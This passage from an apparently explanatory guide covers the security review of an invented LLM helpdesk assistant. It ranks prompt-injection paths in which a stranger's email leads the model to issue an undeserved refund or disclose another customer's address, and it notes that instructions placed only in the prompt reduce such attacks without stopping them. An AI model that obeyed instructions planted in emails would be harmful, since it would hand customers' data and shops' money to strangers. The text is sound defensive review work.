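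A reviewer can instead rank findings by how easily an attacker reaches something valuable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun measure the smallest number of steps from an untrusted input to a privileged action. In version 2, the path from ticket to context, model, tool program and refund has four steps. Because this measure counts every step equally, putting a message queue in front of the payment service would lengthen the path to five steps without making it safer. It makes more sense to count only the steps that can refuse a request.

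*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) combines the two approaches for a clinical assistant by drawing each attack as a tree and scoring the steps with CVSS. In the prompt injection branch, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model, in any of five ways, and then deliver the instruction. In a helpdesk, the first step takes no effort because anyone can send an email.

For the hypothetical helpdesk, the reviewer can start with open paths that lead to irreversible harm, followed by the other open paths and then the narrowed ones. A stranger can attempt to trigger either a reply that discloses another customer's address or an undeserved refund, but the reply would come first because the disclosure can't be undone. CVSS is still suitable for ordinary flaws found during the review, such as an outdated library.

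### The completed record

The record below is invented, like the product. It covers the full review of version 2 and has the date 1 December 2026.

| | (a) Old emails in the search | (b) Shared index | (c) Automatic replies | (c) Refunds | (d) Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision** | Approved with conditions | Approved with conditions | Release in stages | Release after the second stage of replies | Returned for redesign |
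| **Reason** | History improves replies, and a sender check keeps it out of other people's tickets | Help articles are public, so a mix-up discloses little | Code can write the most common replies | Caps limit the loss, but the customer check is new | Memories have no expiry |
| **Conditions** | Old emails only for their verified sender; text in traces kept for 7 days | Only published help articles move; emails stay in 400 separate indexes | Parcel questions at 50 shops, then at all shops, then general questions; an employee approves everything else | All forbidden requests fail; staff can stop refunds within 15 minutes | Fixed fields, 90-day expiry, deletion with the source email |
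| **Accepted risk** | A customer's old email misleads a later reply to the same customer | A customer receives another shop's returns policy | Up to 0.5% of replies contain a serious error that the shop can correct | 100 euros a day for each shop, 2,000 in total | None, because nothing goes live |
| **Accepted by** | Head of product | Head of product | Head of customer service | Owner of each shop that switches refunds on | Nobody |
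| **Acceptance lapses** | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 | 1 June 2027, or when the model changes | Six months after the shop switches refunds on | Not applicable |
| **Measurement that reopens it** | One foreign email in a search result | One foreign marker document, or one email found in the shared index | One disclosure, or five serious errors in a monthly sample of 300 | One refund without a policy decision, or a refund rate 50% above that of employees | A new design |

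The first stage covers 50 shops because fewer would provide too little evidence. All the shops together receive 5,000 parcel questions a month, an average of 12.5 each, so 50 shops would receive about 625. If employees check all 625 replies afterwards and find no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the serious error rate is just under the accepted 0.5%. With 20 shops, it would be about 1.2%. A good system can still miss this target by chance, since a true error rate of 0.1% produces at least one error in 625 replies almost half the time. If that happens, the team can continue for a second month. One error in 1,250 replies gives a bound of about 0.4%, though the second chance makes that result slightly less certain than 95%.

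The monthly sample of 300 replies has a similar purpose once the replies are in service. At an error rate of 0.5%, five or more errors would occur by chance in about 2% of months. If the rate rises to 2%, a count of five or more would reveal the increase in about 70% of months.

The shops accept the refund risk because they pay the refunds, and the helpdesk provider's manager can't accept it for them. For the other changes, whoever accepts the risk must at least have the authority to switch the feature off.

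If nobody renews an acceptance before it expires, the system should return to its previous behaviour. For example, if the head of customer service forgets the 1 June deadline, the assistant goes back to writing drafts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend versioning and rollback mechanisms, which the team needs to try before release. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest timing how long staff take to contain a staged incident. If the assistant sends 17 unaided replies an hour, about 50 more would go out if containment took three hours.

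### Signs of a poor review

A record can look complete even if the review behind it was weak. One sign of a weak review is a control that exists only in the prompt. Prompt instructions help, but they don't stop every attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, which used attacks and tasks chosen because the models were especially vulnerable to them, explicitly telling models to resist planted instructions reduced the average success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. If the 50-euro limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, the exact tests will reveal this, because the program that replaces the model in those tests doesn't read the prompt, and its request for 60 euros will go through.

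Untested assumptions are hard to notice because they often sound like facts. The decision record might state that traces contain no attachments when nobody has opened one to check. Trail of Bits tells teams to check that the code and configuration enforce the controls in the design, for example that a network segment has the expected access rules. A reader can pick three assumptions from the record and ask when the team last tested each one and what it found.

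Risks without owners are often recorded with a phrase such as "the business accepts this risk", or with the name of someone who has left. The quickest check is to call the people named and ask what they accepted. If the head of customer service is named but has never heard of the 0.5%, nobody has accepted that risk.

The diagram can also differ from the deployed system. The team can compare it with the credentials in use, the outgoing network connections and the tools that appear in recent traces. If the traces show a gift-voucher tool that isn't on the diagram, the approval doesn't cover the system that customers are using. The team then has to correct the diagram and review every path through that tool.
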